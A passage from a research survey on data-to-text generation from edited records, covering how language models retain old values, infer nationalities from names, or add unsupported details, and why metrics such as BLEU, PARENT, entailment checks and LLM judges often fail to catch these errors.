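The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. In a third case, a record gave "PIENAP" as the short name of Austria. Tiny Aya left this out and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe, which is true but was not in the record.

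Kochelka and colleagues did not count such cases separately, so the share of errors they account for is unknown. The low averages mean such cases can't be common in the large models. They would still trouble an editor who had corrected a date, since the output would bring back the old date in a fluent sentence.

### Restating a fact and answering a question

A context-memory conflict occurs when a model's input contradicts what it learned in training. Most experiments on these conflicts use question answering, where models often answer from training rather than from the input. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether this also happens in other tasks by keeping the conflicting facts the same and changing only the task.

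They first identified each model's consistent answers by asking the same question in several ways and keeping only the answers that never varied. They then prepared passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

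When the models only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference. When they had to answer a question from the passage alone, contradictions made all six less accurate, even though the prompt told them to disregard their own beliefs. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, relied too much on memory in this task and lost about 31 percentage points when the passage was implausible. In a third task, the models had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 then relied too much on the passage, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief to 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it.

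Sun and colleagues did not test data-to-text generation, but it is more like copying than answering a question. A model has met the answer to "When was the Battle of White Mountain?" many times in training. When it is given a record that contains the date 2013, it isn't asked that question and only has to put the value into a sentence. This would explain why Kochelka and colleagues found so little conflict. The resemblance to copying is incomplete, because the model must also choose a verb, combine several facts and sometimes translate. Memory can influence each of these steps, as it did when Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620.

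### Why did the GEM systems lose more?

The different rating scales explain little of the gap between the studies. SaarLST lost 0.55 points on a scale that spans six, or 9% of the range, while the nine models of 2026 lost 0.049 points on a scale that spans four, or about 1%. However, the large models among the nine were already close to the maximum. Their shortfall from a perfect 5 grew from 0.06 to 0.08, or by about a third, while SaarLST's shortfall from a perfect 7 grew by about half. The gap looks smaller this way, but these rounded figures are too coarse for a firm comparison.

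The choice of rater made a larger difference. For the six systems that took part in both halves of the GEM task, the average drop on the same texts was 0.39 points with human raters and 0.13 with LLM judges. The drop with LLM judges is about 2% of the range, close to the 2026 result. Human raters may not have found a large effect in the newer study, however. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 of its texts by hand, and the LLM judge's scores, compared with theirs, were more lenient towards factual texts than towards counterfactual ones. They had agreed on detailed guidelines for strange records, whereas the GEM raters were crowd workers with brief instructions. Some of the GEM drop may therefore be a reaction to odd sentences, although RDFpyrealb's steady scores limit how much of the drop this can explain.

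Better models are another possible explanation, but it fits the results for the large models better than those for the small ones. The small models made many errors overall, yet counterfactual records lowered their scores by only 0.07 points. A quarter of their texts were in Upper Sorbian, and these scored so low with any record that they could hardly get worse. Even if those scores didn't fall, the average loss in the other three languages would be only about 0.09 points.

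The two studies also used different records. Every GEM record in the human evaluation had at least two triples, while the Czech and Slovak collection includes single facts, which are easier to express. The models also had less memorized knowledge to draw on for the collection's local topics. This last difference may be smaller than it seems, because a person drawn at random from Wikidata is likely to be obscure too.

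The explanation based on the raters has the best support of these, because the GEM texts were scored both ways. To measure the effect of the models, the same people would have to rate texts that old and new models generated from the same records.

Neither study measures what happens when someone edits one field in a famous person's record. Random swaps often produce implausible values, such as 2013 for a battle fought in 1620, and Sun and colleagues found that models relied more on memorized facts when the text was implausible. A birth year changed from 1931 to 1913 would be more plausible, but the person's name, birthplace and occupation would remain in the record as cues to the original year.

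## What kinds of wrong statement appear, and why does the model make them?

A model can make several kinds of error after a record is edited, and one cause is unlikely to explain them all. If it gives Anna Keller's old birth year, it has used a value that is no longer in her record. It can also use the right names but connect them wrongly, for example by describing her as the teacher of her own teacher.

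### Six classes of error

To illustrate every class of error with one record, suppose Keller's record also includes the field "doctoral adviser: Maria Huber". The edit changes Keller's birth year from 1931 to 1913, except in the inferred-attribute example, where it changes Keller's name to Anna Kovács instead.

| Class | Example of a faulty output | Side-effect error? |
|---|---|---|
| Retained value | Anna Keller was born in 1931. | No |
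| Wrong entity | Maria Huber was a chemist from Graz. | Yes |
| Reversed relation | Anna Keller was Maria Huber's doctoral adviser. | Yes |
| Attribute inferred from another field | Anna Kovács was a Hungarian chemist. | Yes, if new |
| Unsupported addition | Anna Keller taught at the University of Vienna. | Yes, if new |
| Omission | Anna Keller was a chemist. | No, counted separately |

A wrong entity counts as a side-effect error only if it affects an unedited field. A retained value concerns the edited field, so it is never a side-effect error.

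Keller's record has no field for nationality or employer. If a tester treats missing fields as unedited, a statement about one of them counts as a side-effect error when it appears only after the edit. For example, "Hungarian" would count if the model had given no nationality for Anna Keller.

An inferred attribute is also unsupported, and a single output rarely shows where it came from. A second edit to the table can help identify the source. Suppose the model calls Keller "Austrian". If it writes "French" when her birthplace is changed from Graz to Lyon, it was relying on the birthplace. If the word changes only when her name does, it was relying on the name. If neither edit changes the word, "Austrian" may be a common word in that position.

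### Errors in unedited biographies

Two studies sorted the errors in generated biographies by hand. Both used unedited inputs, so their counts show the errors models make on ordinary records. The counts can't include retained values, because in an unedited record the remembered value and the given one are usually the same. A model could write Keller's birth year from memory, for example, and it would not be counted as an error because it matched the record.

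The smaller study, *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors* (Wiseman, Backurs and Stratos, 2021), compared two models on 50 random WikiBio examples. One was an encoder-decoder with a copy mechanism. The other, introduced in the paper, finds training examples with similar tables, takes a sentence from one and replaces parts of it. Neither was pre-trained on general text.

| Type of error | Copy model | Splicing model |
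|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the table neither supports nor contradicts it | 5 | 6 |
| Explicit contradiction of the table | 1 | 6 |
| Implicit contradiction of something the table only suggests | 0 | 3 |

The two models invented facts at about the same rate, but the splicing model contradicted the table nine times and the copy model once. The sample is small, but if the errors were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

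The splicing model's errors are unusually easy to trace because its output comes with a list of the pieces it used. Wiseman and colleagues found that contradictions tended to occur when the model copied a piece of another person's biography and then failed to replace it. They had already hidden any words in the borrowed sentences that matched the other person's table, so the remaining errors probably came from wording that the table lacked or expressed differently, such as a nationality. This explanation doesn't apply directly to an ordinary encoder-decoder, which doesn't borrow a particular sentence.

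The larger study, *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?* (Yin and Wan, 2022), had annotators check 1,600 texts, 80 from each of five models on each of four datasets. Two people marked each text for eight types of error and judged how serious each error was. A text was replaced if their scores differed too much, and annotators could skip texts that confused them, so the hardest cases may be missing.

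The score for a type of error depends on its seriousness and its length:

error score = 100 × Σ (weight × number of words in the error) / total number of words

The weight is 1 for a minor error, 3 for a major one and 7 for a critical one. An omission has no words of its own, so it counts as one word. Suppose a sample has 80 sentences of 11 words, and one of them calls Keller a physicist. If the annotators consider this a major error, it adds 3 / 880 × 100, or 0.34 points. A difference of a few tenths of a point can therefore come from a single mistake.

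The scores for WikiBio are below, and lower is better.

| Model | Distorted facts | Unsupported content | Omissions | Needless details from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 2.73 | 4.52 | 8.82 | 0.38 |
| The same with a copy gate | 2.97 | 3.51 | 7.70 | 1.47 |
| T5-small | 3.35 | 1.22 | 8.44 | 0.69 |
| T5-base | 2.17 | 1.32 | 4.83 | 0 |
| BART-base | 2.70 | 1.15 | 9.61 | 0.15 |

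"Distorted facts" covers wrong entities and reversed relations, while "unsupported content" covers additions and inferred attributes. Yin and Wan use "Addition", the label of the last column, for true details that the text did not need, so it matches none of the six classes.

Pre-training cut unsupported content by almost three quarters compared with the plain Transformer, but did not clearly reduce distorted facts. Omissions had the highest score for every model, but they are the hardest to judge here because nobody specified which fields a WikiBio sentence should mention. Chisholm and colleagues checked 50 Wikipedia first sentences and found that the human editors had left out 39% of the available facts.

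In one annotated error from WebNLG, the record listed Round Rock as the largest city in Williamson County, Texas, and Georgetown as the county seat. The model wrote that Georgetown was the largest city and did not mention a county seat. It had attached a name from the record to the wrong relation. A reader without the record would have no reason to suspect an error.

### A new name and a new nationality

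Models, like people, apparently associate names with other facts about a person. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries of articles about people in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They replaced the person's name with one associated with another nationality and left the other biographical details alone. Only the name should have changed in the summary, but models sometimes changed the nationality too.

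In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) ran the resulting 71,763 test articles through two encoder-decoders they had fine-tuned on news summaries. In one example, BART called a footballer Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen. The rates below are the percentage of summaries that gave a nationality different from the article's.

| Region associated with the new name | BART-large | Flan-T5-base |
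|---|---|---|
| America | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Africa | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Europe | 7.55 | 0.57 |
| Asia | 13.41 | 2.39 |
| All | 5.61 | 0.76 |

BART's overall rate amounts to about 4,000 wrong summaries. The rate was 16 times as high for Asian names as for American ones. The edits changed only names, so most of that gap must come from them. Unfamiliarity alone explains the gap poorly, because African names caused few errors. A name may have to be both recognisable and strongly tied to one country before it overrides the article, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

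Flan-T5's much lower rate is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that its training on many kinds of instructions helped. But the rate is a share of all summaries, including those that mention no nationality, so a model that mentions nationality less often would also have a lower rate. Ladhak and colleagues found that more abstractive models, which reword the article more freely, invented more nationalities. Gupta and colleagues lowered BART's rate to 1.76% with a training method that disturbs the encoder's vectors.

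No one has measured the same rate for tables, and it could be higher or lower. A table labels its values, so a field such as "nationality: Austrian" should be easier to follow than a mention somewhere in an article. But many infoboxes have no such field, and the first sentence of a biography has an obvious place for a nationality. In the sample that Chisholm and colleagues checked, Wikipedia editors stated a person's citizenship 81% of the time when Wikidata had it. After "Anna Kovács was a", a model trained on such sentences is likely to produce a nationality, and the only strong hints about which one are her name and Graz.

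BART invented a birthplace in Rio de Janeiro for "Jacopo" Raffray, which may be an example of this, but Wu and colleagues' search had changed more than his name.

Annotators do not always treat an inference from a name as an error. Wiseman and colleagues counted sentences as implicit contradictions when they gave a person a different gender or nationality from the one the name strongly suggested. By that standard, a model should infer "Hungarian" from Kovács, or at least not write "French". Ladhak and colleagues treat relying on the name as the mistake when the source has other information. The only rule the two standards share is that a model should not contradict a stated nationality. If the record doesn't give a nationality, a strictly faithful sentence would leave it out. Leaving out gender is harder in English, because a second sentence will usually need "he" or "she".

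Changing a person's gender in the source text can also lead a model to add new claims. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) made male and female versions of 683 news articles by changing first names, pronouns and titles. A BART model trained on BBC summaries described women as the "first woman" or "first female" in a position 23 times, but used "first man" only once and "first male" never. One summary called Melissa Levin the first female executive of her company, which the article did not support. These are few cases among thousands of summaries, and the pronouns changed along with the names, so the effect can't be attributed to names alone.

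### Old names that come back

A model can write the original name even after the input has been edited, just as Llama 4 Scout wrote the original date, 1620, when it described the Battle of White Mountain. Steen and Markert found such names when they looked for invented people in the summaries of their news articles.

The test used 20 edited versions of each article, 13,660 in all, which kept the surnames. An article about Mikhail Gorbachev might call him James Gorbachev but still mention the Soviet Union. Some summaries included people's names that were not in the edited article. BART wrote "Mikhail Gorbachev" 104 times. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a decoder-only chat model, wrote "Erich Honecker" 74 times and "Mikhail Gorbachev" 53 times.

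Some of these are additions rather than restored names, because the article gave only a surname and the model supplied the first name. Steen and Markert did not count the two separately, so the rate of restored names is unknown. The totals may also depend on a handful of articles. With 20 versions of each article, six would be enough to produce 104 mentions of Gorbachev.

Some completions were probably also wrong. BART wrote "George W. Bush" 315 times, but the other names suggest that many of the articles date from around 1989, when his father was president. A model that completes a famous name from a surname can easily pick the wrong family member.

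Steen and Markert connect the restored names with context-memory conflicts, but they did not test the connection. Comparing famous people with obscure ones could test this, since a model can restore only a name it has learned. They repeated the experiment with new surnames, but to check whether invented people were still mostly men, not whether fewer old names returned.

### Does fluency outweigh the record?

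Tian and colleagues conjecture that the decoder favours fluent wording over the record, which could explain retained values, additions and wrong entities. An example from Chisholm and colleagues fits this conjecture. According to his record, the racing driver Bob Cortner was born in 1927 and died on 19 May 1959. One of their models gave his date of death as 19 May 2005 and called him a professional boxer. The day and month were right, and the wrong year was plausible for a man born in 1927.

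Tian and colleagues tried to measure the balance. They calculate an attention score *A*, between 0 and 1, from the relative sizes of the two vectors that their decoder adds together, one from the record and one for the preceding words. A high score means that the record had a large influence on the next word. A second model then estimates *P*, the probability of the word with most of the record's details removed, and the two give a confidence score:

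confidence = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *P*

With invented figures, "born" might have *A* = 0.3 and *P* = 0.9, for a confidence of 0.93. The model can predict it with little use of the record because most biographies contain it. "Chemist" might have *A* = 0.8 and *P* = 0.02, for a confidence of about 0.80. "Austrian", with *A* = 0.3 and *P* = 0.1, would reach only 0.37, which indicates that the word carries information but the model relied little on the record to produce it.

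Tian and colleagues observed attention scores of about 0.6 to 0.9 for words that the table supported. Scores for unsupported words ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, like those for stock words such as "is". This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If the record has no occupation, the decoder has nothing relevant to attend to, so the missing field may cause the low attention. A better test would be a case where the model states the old birth year after the record is edited, because the new year is in the record and the decoder should attend to it, but Tian and colleagues used no edited records.

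They did, however, train a pointer-generator to favour words with high confidence, and the share of sentences that raters judged faithful rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. The sentences also became shorter, from 19.1 to 17.0 words on average, which left fewer chances for error.

Only part of the gain came from the attention score. The full method raised PARENT precision from 77.59 to 79.52. When Tian and colleagues replaced the confidence score with the model's ordinary probability for each word, precision was still 78.77, so about 60% of the improvement remained without any special measure of attention. Countering the decoder's reliance on fluent wording helped in these tests, which suggests that this reliance is a cause of wrong statements, but the evidence that weak attention is the specific fault is thin.

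### Is copying the weak point?

Another explanation is that models fail to reproduce rare names and numbers. If so, a copy gate should reduce distorted facts. In Yin and Wan's comparison, adding a gate to a Transformer lowered the score for distorted facts by 3.6 to 4.1 points on restaurants, WebNLG and ToTTo. On WikiBio, the score barely changed, going from 2.73 to 2.97.

Copying therefore matters in some datasets, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of distorted facts in biographies. The annotators did not record how rare each misreported word was, so the claim about rare words is still a conjecture. Cortner's death year doesn't support it, because 1959 is a common number in biographies.

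But the gate worsened the score for needless details on every dataset except restaurants. The largest rise was on ToTTo, from 4.38 to 11.01. Yin and Wan suspect that once the decoder has begun to copy, it tends to keep copying.

The Georgetown error points to a different weakness, because the model wrote the city's name correctly but used it for the wrong relation. A county's seat and its largest city are both towns linked to that county, so the two entries look much alike. Reversed relations may arise in a similar way, because "Keller, adviser, Huber" and "Huber, adviser, Keller" contain the same words in a different order. Kochelka and colleagues counted reversed relations, but neither they nor the two annotation studies tested why the reversals occur.

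### What the training texts contribute

The link between names and nationalities has the firmest support of the proposed causes, at least for summaries, because changing only the name changed the nationality the model stated. When a model learns this link is less clear. Ladhak and colleagues trace it to pre-training. They could lower the error rate by changing the fine-tuning data or method, but the kinds of association stayed the same.

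Steed, Panda and colleagues, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a different conclusion for two classification tasks. Reducing a model's biases before fine-tuning had little effect on its later behaviour, and biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the differences between groups. Their models chose labels and could not add a nationality to a sentence, so both results may be right. A biography model could learn the association from general text and again from thousands of infoboxes and first sentences.

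Even a single training example may be enough to cause an error. Tian and colleagues imagine a dataset with only one Walter, who is a pilot. A model trained on it could learn "Walter is a pilot" as a fixed phrase, and if a chemist's name were then changed to Walter, the model might call him a pilot. They raise this as a risk but did not test it.

There is good evidence that references containing more than the record cause unsupported additions, since Anders and colleagues obtained better scores after filtering out such references. These additions can be very specific. In the summaries that Steen and Markert examined, the BART model trained on BBC texts named the journalist Farai Sevenzo 352 times, although none of the articles mentioned him. It had evidently learned a stock opening for a series of letters from journalists and attached it to unrelated news.

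Noise can't be the whole explanation, because unsupported content also appears with cleaner references. People had revised the ToTTo texts, yet Yin and Wan scored the unsupported content of T5-base and BART-base at 1.86 and 1.79 on that dataset, both higher than on the noisy WikiBio. They suggest that pre-trained models learn so much from general text that they add inaccurate details. However, all three pre-trained models had less unsupported content than the plain Transformer on every dataset. Pre-training may still change what kind of error remains, by giving the model true facts to recall in place of random guesses. An annotation study of unedited records would be a poor way to test this.

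Omissions seem to have a separate cause. Yin and Wan suggest that long inputs are hard to encode in full. Chisholm and colleagues found partial support for this: the BLEU score of their basic model fell as the number of facts in the record grew. But when they also trained the model to recover the record from its own sentence, the score held up for long records. The sentences contained 5.2 facts on average, up from 4.5, without getting longer. The basic model had evidently left out facts that a network of the same design could include, so record length was not the only obstacle.

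## Why do the wrong statements pass common checks?

"Anna Keller (born 12 March 1931) was a chemist from Graz" reads equally well whether her record gives the year as 1931 or 1913. To catch a wrong year, a check has to compare the year in the sentence with the year in the record. Most common checks compare the sentence with something else, or include the year in an average score that it barely affects.

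### Fluency

Some checks measure only how well a text reads. A program can compute its perplexity, and people can rate its grammar and flow. Neither method uses the record, so a wrong year or town doesn't lower the score as long as it fits the sentence.

The more fluent of two systems can be the less faithful one. In the human ratings that Sedoc and colleagues collected for all the English datasets of the GEM task, DCU-NLG-Small, which has a T5 rewriting step, scored higher for grammar than the purely rule-based RDFpyrealb (5.09 against 4.44 out of 7) but lower for "no additions" (4.31 against 5.24).

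### Word overlap

BLEU scores an output by comparing it with a reference text. It calculates the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four tokens, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. It also lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference for Keller's record is "Anna Keller (born 12 March 1931 in Graz) was a chemist whose doctoral adviser was Maria Huber." It has 20 tokens, counting the brackets and the full stop. If a model writes the same sentence with the year 1913, the error spoils one of the 20 single tokens, two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 sequences of three and four of the 17 sequences of four:

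BLEU = (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

If the year were the last of the 20 tokens, it would spoil only one sequence of each length, and BLEU would be about 0.95. The score therefore depends on where the year appears, even though its position doesn't affect how serious the error is.

A correct paraphrase of the same length gets a BLEU score of only 0.55: "The chemist Anna Keller (born 12 March 1931 in Graz) had Maria Huber as a doctoral adviser." ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gives 0.95 to the sentence with the wrong year and 0.70 to the paraphrase. In *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) make the general point that such scores do not distinguish a paraphrase from a made-up statement.

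Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which dilutes the error further. In 100 sentences like Keller's, five wrong years would lower a perfect score of 100 to 99.3. By comparison, shuffling the rows and columns of tables lowered T5's score by more than 3 points.

In a more extreme case, Dhingra and colleagues scored three invented sentences about the drummer Michael Dahlquist against the Wikipedia reference, which ends "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm".

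| Ending of the sentence | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because the reference also has a place and the word "band" in that position. The third sentence, which takes Seattle from the infobox, has the lowest ROUGE score.

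Dhingra and colleagues also compared the scores with 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts. Across 13 settings of one pointer-generator model, ROUGE correlated negatively with human preference (−0.585), so tuning the model by ROUGE would have tended to make it worse. BLEU correlated positively (0.407).

BERTScore ranked the six systems exactly as BLEU did on the English texts of the GEM task, although it compares vectors instead of the words themselves and should in principle be closer to meaning. Sedoc and colleagues found no positive correlation between its rankings and the human rankings for omissions and additions. One possible reason is that different years, or different towns, have similar vectors.

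### PARENT

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT for references that say more than the table. In the simpler of its two versions, each sequence of one to four tokens in the output earns credit as follows:

- 1, if the reference contains the sequence
- otherwise, the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table

Precision is the average credit, calculated for each length and combined in a geometric mean as in BLEU. Recall has two parts:

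recall = (reference recall)^(1−λ) × (table recall)^λ

Reference recall is the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains. Each sequence is weighted by the share of its words that are in the table, so leaving out "Silkworm" lowers this recall only slightly. Table recall is the share of each field value's words that appear in the output in the same order, averaged over the fields. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two kinds of recall. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

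PARENT ranks the three sentences about Dahlquist correctly, but the one that wrongly names the Grateful Dead scores only 0.08 below the best. When whole systems were compared on WikiBio, PARENT's average correlation with human preference was 0.838, against 0.478 for BLEU. For individual pairs of texts, it picked the one people had preferred about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since only one person judged each pair.

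PARENT gives credit for a word if it occurs anywhere in the table, whichever field it belongs to. Suppose the output swaps the two chemists: "Maria Huber (born 12 March 1931 in Graz) was a chemist whose doctoral adviser was Anna Keller." Keller's record supports none of this, yet PARENT precision is 0.92 and table recall is perfect, because every value appears in full. Rebuffel and colleagues warn of the same weakness in records with several people. In a report on a basketball game, "James Harden scored 20 points" could be rated highly if any player had scored 20.

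Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TABREX*, raise the opposite objection, that PARENT cannot tell harmless reformatting from a factual error. They did not test this, but for dates it follows from the formula. If the record has "12 March 1931", the reformatted "March 12, 1931" and the wrong "12 March 1913" each keep two of the three words in the right order, so table recall for the field is two thirds in both cases.

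### Why the reference has to change with the record

After an edit, an outdated reference can reverse the result, as in Wu and colleagues' attack on BART. Suppose someone changes Keller's birth year from 1931 to 1913, and the model produces the 20-token sentence with one of the two years. The table gives the scores against the edited record, with λ set to 0.5.

| Reference | Output | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT |
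|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (1931) | 1931, retained value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Old (1931) | 1913, correct | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Updated (1913) | 1931, retained value | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Updated (1913) | 1913, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even PARENT gives a higher score to the model that ignored the edit when the reference text is the old one, because it gives full credit to any sequence that occurs in the reference without checking it against the record. Only the table part of recall counts against the old year.

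Updating the reference puts the outputs in the right order, but the one with the wrong year still scores 0.89. A birth year is easy to replace when the reference states it once, but a new birthplace may also require a new nationality, and a new name may require new pronouns. In WikiBio, the reference can also contain details that are true only of the original person and appear nowhere in the record.

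New references can also cause problems. On the counterfactual Wikidata records in the GEM task, nearly all systems scored unexpectedly high on BLEU and similar measures, but human raters mostly scored the same texts lower than those written from factual records. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the references they collected.

### Entailment and question answering

Other automatic checks do not use a reference. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turn the record into plain template sentences such as "Anna Keller was born in Graz". They then use a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, or logically implies it. The output has left something out if it does not entail the template sentences, and it contains something extra or wrong if they do not entail it.

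A retained value should fail the entailment check in both directions, because the text omits the new year and the record doesn't support the old one. Dušek and Kasner report high accuracy in finding faulty outputs on two datasets. That accuracy may not carry over to edits of two digits, where the faulty sentence is almost identical to the correct one. The check also depends on what the entailment model labels as following from the record. If it labels a chemist born in Graz as Austrian, an inferred nationality will pass.

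Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval generate questions from the source and from the output, then check whether both give the same answers. A question about Keller's birth date tests the wrong fact directly. But if the program compares answers by the words they share, "12 March 1931" and "12 March 1913" still earn partial credit because two of the three words match. The answer to a question about her birth year alone would get no credit, so the result depends partly on how the question is worded.

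The model that answers the questions can also make mistakes, because facts it has memorised can interfere, as they did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. For a famous person, the model might give the year it memorised, regardless of the year in the text. It would then miss an error or report one that isn't there.

### Tests on altered tables

Anvekar and colleagues tested how altering tables affects the results of checks. They studied the reverse task, generating tables from text, but their alterations resemble the edits to records. A language model wrote programs that made 12 altered versions of each of 710 tables. Half of the versions kept the data, for example by reordering rows or converting units, and half changed it by swapping numbers, deleting rows or adding misspellings. People ranked the versions by how well they matched the original.

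The figures are rank correlations with the human order. The second column comes from a separate test on tables that language models had generated.

| Check | Altered tables | Generated tables |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| QuestEval | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| TabXEval | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| TABREX | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Anvekar and colleagues propose TABREX, which breaks the text and the table into triples, matches them and lists what is missing, extra or different. TabXEval did better than TABREX on the altered tables, although they claim that TABREX agrees best with the experts. However, TabXEval needs a correct reference table, and it gave tied scores about 45% of the time. Every check did poorly on generated tables.

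Exact match and a prompted language model that scored tables from 0 to 10 both became much worse at detecting real changes as the alterations became subtler. QuestEval often lowered its score for harmless reordering.

These rankings are weaker evidence about single wrong values than they seem. The annotators had instructions to penalise missing columns most heavily, then extra columns and missing rows, and only then wrong values. A table with one false year would therefore rank above one that lacked a column, and a check could agree well with this order even if it gave little weight to years.

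### LLM judges

An LLM judge can compare a text directly with the edited record, without a reference text. In the GEM task, four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) received the same instructions as the human raters. SaarLST's "no additions" score from the human raters fell from 5.88 on factual records to 5.33 on counterfactual ones. Its score from the LLM judges fell less, from 6.86 to 6.66.

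The judges had very often given the maximum score of 7, which left little room for differences. Their average fell from 6.86 to 6.66, which more than doubled its distance from the maximum, so they did respond to the change. But 6.66 out of 7 looks like a pass, and someone who saw only that number would have no reason to read the texts.

The judges were better at ranking systems than at rating single texts. Their ranking of the six systems on "no additions" had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. For individual texts, the correlation was mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. Finding a harmful edit depends on rating individual texts accurately, because one retained date in a hundred biographies hardly changes a system's average score.

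Newer judges also disagree with one another. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, the loss of faithfulness on counterfactual records was 0.049 points when Kimi K3 judged the texts and 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts. The gap is wider for some types of error. In texts that large models wrote from records they had labelled counterfactual, DeepSeek flagged unsupported information 10.7% of the time and Kimi 0.7%.

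To choose a judge, Kochelka and colleagues compared ratings from five set-ups with their own. They did this on 540 texts that they had also used to tune the prompt, and on 108 further texts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Agreement, 540 texts | Agreement, 108 texts | Same score, 108 texts |
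|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

DeepSeek was clearly the weakest, although Kochelka and colleagues had used it to tune the prompt. It might have seemed good enough on the first sample alone, where 80.9% of its scores were within one point of the human scores. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human scores but cost too much to run on every text.

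Kimi's smaller figure is also biased. On the texts that people also rated, Kimi scored factual outputs 0.35 points higher than people did and counterfactual outputs 0.16 points higher. It therefore exaggerated the difference between the two by 0.19 points, about four times the penalty it measured in the full collection. The rated sample deliberately included many poor texts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are compatible with a true penalty of zero. In the GEM task the bias was in the opposite direction, as judges' scores dropped less than people's, so no standard correction would fit both cases.

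It isn't clear that the judges marked texts down for sounding false. When asked to classify the sentences, DeepSeek called 44.7% of the counterfactual ones factual, and Kimi called 44.4% of the factual ones counterfactual. Neither was harsher than the human raters on the sentences it classified as counterfactual. Telling DeepSeek which kind of record it had been given made it 0.148 points more lenient and lowered its agreement with people.

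Sun and colleagues found that using a model to judge free-text answers became unreliable when the correct answer in the context contradicted what the judge had learned in training, so they switched most of their tasks to multiple choice. A judge could fail in the same way on an edited biography of a famous person, by accepting the real birth year it learned in training when the edited data gives a different one.

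### Human readers

A reader who sees only the biography cannot spot a plausible wrong year. A reader who also has the record can in principle check the year easily, but people rating a text for accuracy also seem to react to its style. In the GEM task, people gave the human-written WebNLG texts only 5.05 for "no additions", while the LLM judges gave them 6.67. The human raters also found these texts less fluent than most of the machine-written ones.

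Human ratings of accuracy and fluency for the Spanish texts correlated at around 0.7. There were only three systems, and the good ones may simply be good at both. But Sedoc and colleagues did not find the same link in the LLM judges' ratings, which supports their view that style influenced the human accuracy scores. If it did, a fluent sentence with a wrong date would get a higher accuracy score than it should.

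Agreement between raters is weak evidence that their scores are right. For "no additions", agreement was 0.67 in English and 0.85 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect. Part of this agreement comes from selection, because the organisers had removed English and Spanish raters who disagreed too often with the others. Raters who share a habit can also agree on a wrong score. Sedoc and colleagues say some Spanish raters may have used language models to do the work.

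### Checking field by field

The right check for edited records is to compare each field in the output with its expected value. A tester can start with a plain text search. If Keller's birth year was changed from 1931 to 1913, the program searches the output for both years, and finding "1931" is strong evidence that the model kept the old year.

Searching the text for a birth year doesn't show whose birth year it is. The sentence that swaps Keller and Huber would pass because it contains every correct value. To catch the error, a program has to extract the facts from the text as fields or triples, each attached to the right person, and compare them with the record. It also has to treat "March 12, 1913" and "12 March 1913" as the same date.

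Extracting facts from a text is difficult. Dhingra and colleagues trained a pointer-generator to rebuild WikiBio tables from their reference texts, and its F-score was only 35.1%. The task must account for some of that low score, since a one-sentence biography leaves out much of the table and the network had to guess the rest. A model that has learned to guess missing facts is poorly suited to detecting facts that another model guessed. Averaged over 1,100 tables, scores based on the extracted facts still ranked systems almost as well as PARENT did, but in comparisons between two texts they matched the human choice only 58.8% of the time.

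Current language models should extract facts much better, and the task resembles the copying task of Sun and colleagues, in which memory hardly interfered. Anvekar and colleagues use a language model to extract triples from text and simple rules to extract them from tables. Rules then match identical subjects and relations, and a model handles the rest. They acknowledge that this takes more computation and that results vary somewhat between runs. Kochelka and colleagues instead had their judge score each text and name the triples it stated incorrectly.

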